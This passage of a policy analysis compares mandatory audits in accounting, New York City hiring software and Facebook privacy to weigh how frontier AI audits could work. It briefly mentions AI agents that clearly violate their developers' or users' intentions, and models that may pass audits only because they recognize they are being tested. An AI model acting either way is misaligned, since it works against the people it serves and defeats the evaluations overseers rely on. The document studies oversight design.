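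The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and to open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. METR had already documented dozens of such incidents across the major AI companies. But under a voluntary system, a company that keeps a poor log gives investigators less to examine and may look safer than one that keeps a good log.

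Refusals are also hard to see. METR lists the reviews it finished, but not the companies that turned it down or ignored its requests. California and New York could require developers to disclose which reviews they refused or cut short, and why. This would be a modest addition to the states' clauses on third parties and would give the public some information about companies missing from the voluntary record.

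## Results of mandatory audits in other industries

Companies can't refuse a mandatory audit, but the auditors may still find nothing. Some industries have had such audits long enough to show how often that happens. In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution far more truthfully once plants no longer chose and paid them. The EU's audits of online platforms produced public answers but left large gaps. American audits of company accounts, hiring software and privacy offer more evidence about what makes an audit useful.

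### Company accounts after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The opinion must be adverse if the auditor finds a single "material weakness," a flaw that creates a reasonable possibility of a significant error going undetected. Section 404 is the nearest precedent for the assessment of internal controls in Illinois, because an auditor can fail a company whose procedures are weak even if its figures are correct.

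Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares never had to obtain the auditor's opinion, and researchers have used that cutoff to study the requirement's effects. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) found that compliance led small companies to report their earnings more cautiously, but that its costs reduced their market value. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that, between 2007 and 2014, exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees. It also estimated that some left weak controls unrepaired, which reduced earnings by $719 million, and did not disclose them, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. The last two figures are much less certain than the savings because they rely on a statistical model to identify which companies probably had undisclosed weaknesses.

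The audits seem to have improved reporting, at a cost that burdened small companies. The cost matters less for frontier developers, whose revenue is many times larger.

However, opinions on internal controls have been poor early warnings of accounting errors. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of control weaknesses. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses while their accounts were wrong, and that share fell over time. Managers and auditors often recognized a weak control only after the error was discovered.

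### Who inspects the accounting firms

The PCAOB, which supervises the auditors of public companies, inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller firms every three years. Its most serious finding, Part I.A, means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough supporting evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates below overstate how common the problem is across all audits. The rates combine figures from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

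| Year of inspection | Deficient audits, four largest firms | Deficient audits, all inspected firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | — |
| 2021 | 16% | — |
| 2022 | 26% | — |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 39% |
| 2025 | 8% | — |

Smaller firms do worse. In 2025, inspectors found serious deficiencies in about a third of the audits they checked at BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms by size. In 2024, they found problems in about half of those they checked at eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The worst results are for audits of brokerage firms, which the board still inspects under a temporary program. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) puts their 2025 deficiency rate at 66 percent. These results show that, more than two decades after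 Enron, a signed opinion from a qualified auditor still doesn't guarantee that the auditor did the required work.

The fall to 8 percent may partly reflect more lenient inspectors rather than a remarkable improvement by the firms. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, puts the odds that the fall was a statistical fluke at 1 in 14,000. He notes that if the recent trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 percent. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37 percent to 5 percent in two years.

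Kramer suspects that leniency explains the lower rates, but admits that this is speculation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board, has replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. Audit firms see draft findings and can challenge them in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the board removed any. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit firms, attributes the lower rates to meaningful progress.

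Enforcement weakened over the same period. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Most of the cases dated from before the board's chair was forced out in July.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, a nonprofit whose standards the government would approve. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that such a body should publish enough about its own work for outsiders to judge it. For instance, it could disclose how many draft findings it withdrew each year and why, without naming the clients.

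### Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City was the first place to require audits of commercial AI. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their websites and tell applicants about the software.

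The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's selection rate of 40 percent, divided by the men's 50 percent, gives an impact ratio of 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

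Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as job seekers might. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14, or about 5 percent, had posted an audit.

Nobody can know whether 95 percent of these employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its use of software is covered, and outsiders can't see how it makes hiring decisions. The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers could use the same program to rank applicants, yet only the one that gives the ranking more weight than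 any other factor would need an audit.

If no audit can be found on an employer's website, the employer might not use software the law covers, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or might never have heard of the law. It might also still be looking for an auditor, have hidden the audit deep in its website, or have paid for an audit and suppressed a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," because the missing audit proves neither compliance nor a violation. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

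Some employers probably did suppress their audits. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to post them. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were that low. Employers had a good reason not to post audits, because a posted audit could help someone sue for discrimination, while the fine for not posting one is at most $1,500 a day per violation. This supports the worry about AI audit reports becoming evidence in lawsuits, at least where companies can withhold them unnoticed.

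### What the published bias audits were worth

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find through November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations. In this larger collection, 53 percent of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers did not hide every unfavorable result.

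The audits were often poor. In 83 percent, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can greatly affect the results. If another 50 people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and the software had rejected them all, the women's ratio could be as low as 0.53, if all 50 were women, or as high as 1, if all 50 were men. Some auditors had no data on real applicants and used test data instead. In at least one case, the auditor used a computer to generate applicants' scores at random, which cannot show how the software treats people.

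Auditors even did the arithmetic differently. Under the law, an impact ratio can't exceed 1, because each group is compared with the most successful one. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors who can't apply a one-line formula consistently will find it much harder to agree on whether safeguards against biological weapons are adequate.

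### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective." The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State reviewers examined the same set and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The reviewers also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75 percent never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

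The department relied on complaints, which was a poor strategy because applicants can hardly ever see violations of this law. Six months earlier, its commissioner had testified that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The commissioner also noted that the department had received few complaints, but the test calls suggest one reason for that.

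The department accepted most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. But it declined to look for violations without waiting for complaints, study why complaints were so rare, or fully investigate the potential violations the state had found, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, performs many of these audits. The city may now enforce the law more strictly. Under a new mayor and commissioner, the department has more money, more staff and a research division, and has made algorithmic decisions a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026).

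### Privacy assessments of Facebook

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, often settles privacy cases with a 20-year order that requires the company to hire an outside assessor every two years. Facebook came under such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of sharing information it had told users they could keep private.

The FTC's order required the assessor to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of its size and type, and certify that they worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. Facebook chose the assessor, with the FTC's approval, and paid it. Facebook had to send the FTC the first report, but later ones only on request.

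The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that they were effective. In December 2015, during that period, Facebook had learned that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. About 270,000 people had installed the quiz, but Facebook had allowed apps to collect information about users' friends, so the developer may have obtained data on as many as 87 million people. Most of the public learned of this from the press in March 2018. The redacted version of PwC's report that became public the next month contains no warning about it.

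PwC gave its opinion on Facebook's privacy program as the company's management had described it, so an assessor could confirm that each listed control was working without judging whether the controls were adequate. For example, Facebook relied heavily on developers' promises to follow its rules. In a 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook gave developers access without screening them and enforced the rules unevenly. Testing that weakness would have required following users' data from Facebook into developers' apps. The order's wording was broad enough to cover such testing, since it referred to protecting users' information, but in practice the assessment was closer to a compliance audit against Facebook's own description of its program.

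In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its assessor now has to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely mainly on what managers say. The FTC can remove the assessor. In 2023, the agency said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy program, and cited them when it proposed further restrictions. Facebook's parent company, Meta, contested the proposal. The same kind of audit produced a critical report after the FTC changed the assessor's duties, though this is only one company, and it was under far more scrutiny by then.

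### Features that went with useful results

| | Who must be audited | Criteria | Check on the auditor | Regulator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Public companies above a size cutoff | Detailed public standards | Regular inspections | Active, but weaker since 2025 | More cautious reporting, late warnings |
| New York hiring software | Employers that decide they are covered | A ratio with no minimum | None in practice | Waited for complaints | Few audits, many of little use |
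| Facebook, 2012 order | One named company | Largely the company's own description | Approval at the start | Acted after press reports | A clean report during a serious failure |
| Facebook, 2019 order | One named company | Detailed duties in the order | FTC can remove the assessor | Active | Weaknesses reported to the FTC |

Clear coverage is essential but not enough. The 2012 order clearly required Facebook to get an assessment, and the assessment still failed. The impact ratios above 1 show that someone also needs to check how auditors apply set criteria. Because these features tend to occur together, the cases can't show how much each one contributes, but they suggest that a law missing several of them will produce unreliable reports.

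Illinois's law defines fairly clearly which companies it covers, using revenue and computing thresholds, but outsiders can't measure how much computing a company used in training. If a large AI company publishes no audit in 2028, the public may not know whether it broke the law or trained its models just below the computing threshold. Legislators could prevent a repeat of New York's problem by requiring every AI developer above the revenue threshold to file a signed statement, even if it believes it is exempt, and by treating failure to file as a violation. A company claiming exemption would have to give its reasons and the size of its largest training run, in confidence if necessary.

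The state is weaker on the other features. Auditors judge a company largely against its own framework, as happened with Facebook in 2012, and nobody inspects the auditors. The Attorney General can sue, but the emergency management agency that receives the reports could easily end up like New York's consumer department, administering a technical law without specialists to read the audits.

### Whether audits create false assurance

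Critics worry that a bad audit is worse than none, because people trust the company more and take fewer precautions. This can happen only if an auditor gives a company a good opinion it doesn't deserve and someone relies on that opinion.

Audits in other industries have often given unwarranted assurance. PwC passed Facebook's controls, and many auditors approved internal controls that later proved weak. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor of hiring software issued "passed" verdicts even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. A software vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases," which no audit under New York City's Local Law 144 could establish.

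There is less evidence that people relied on these opinions. Early news coverage described the New York law as making companies prove that their software was free of bias, which probably misled some readers. But trained students could rarely find the audits, so the audits can't have reassured many job seekers. Regulators may be the more important audience. The FTC had outside assessments in place at Facebook for years and opened its investigation only after the press reports. It's impossible to know whether the agency would have investigated sooner without the assessments, but an official with too many cases has an obvious reason to leave alone a company with a clean report.

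The comparison also has to include what companies say when no auditor checks them. At the exempt companies Ge and colleagues studied, managers still assessed their own controls, and some apparently reported that weak controls were fine. Frontier AI developers already publish reassuring statements about their safeguards. A mediocre audit would add false assurance only if the auditor had discovered little and the public trusted the auditor more than the company. That danger is real when an audit has a strong label but the auditor had little access, though it is small if the auditor states plainly how little the audit covered.

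Auditors can make a favorable opinion less likely to mislead by stating the conditions under which it holds. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system may become misleading "within days or weeks" as the company changes its models and software. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, an opinion might hold only while the company's filter covers every customer. If the company launched a product without the filter, it could no longer cite the opinion. Legislators could also prohibit companies from advertising that they "passed" an audit without linking to its scope and limits.

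### Where AI differs

PCAOB inspectors checked 64 audits at each of the four largest firms in 2025, enough to show that a sharp improvement was not luck. A frontier AI law might produce eight audits a year. Even if a quarter of such audits were deficient on average, an inspector who checked all eight would find no deficiencies in about one year out of ten. It will therefore take a long time to gather enough data to judge auditors statistically, and a supervisor will have to read each audit closely. But with so few companies, officials can know every one and notice immediately when a report is missing, whereas New York City had thousands of employers to watch.

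Methods for measuring AI safety are much less mature than those used in accounting. Financial auditors apply standards refined over decades and can trace most figures to a bank statement or an invoice. An auditor of a frontier model may not know whether it behaved well because it is safe or because it recognized a test, and better auditor training and stricter inspections would not fix that.

The hardest difference to deal with is the lack of feedback on whether AI audits work. False accounts tend to come out eventually, when a company runs out of money or has to correct its figures, and researchers can then check what the auditor reported. A catastrophe caused by AI may never happen even at a careless company, so ten years without one would be weak evidence that audits worked. Suppose, for illustration, that eight developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year,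 and that good audits would halve that chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be 45 percent without audits and 67 percent with them.

Other industries also learned mostly from disasters. Congress wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron, and the FTC wrote its stricter order after Cambridge Analytica. An equivalent failure in AI could kill many people, so regulators need to learn from smaller ones. After each serious incident or near miss, such as the attack on Hugging Face, a regulator could look up the company's last audit and record whether the auditor examined the control that failed and what the auditor concluded. Over several years, these records would show which auditors tend to miss problems and which kinds of controls auditors rarely test.
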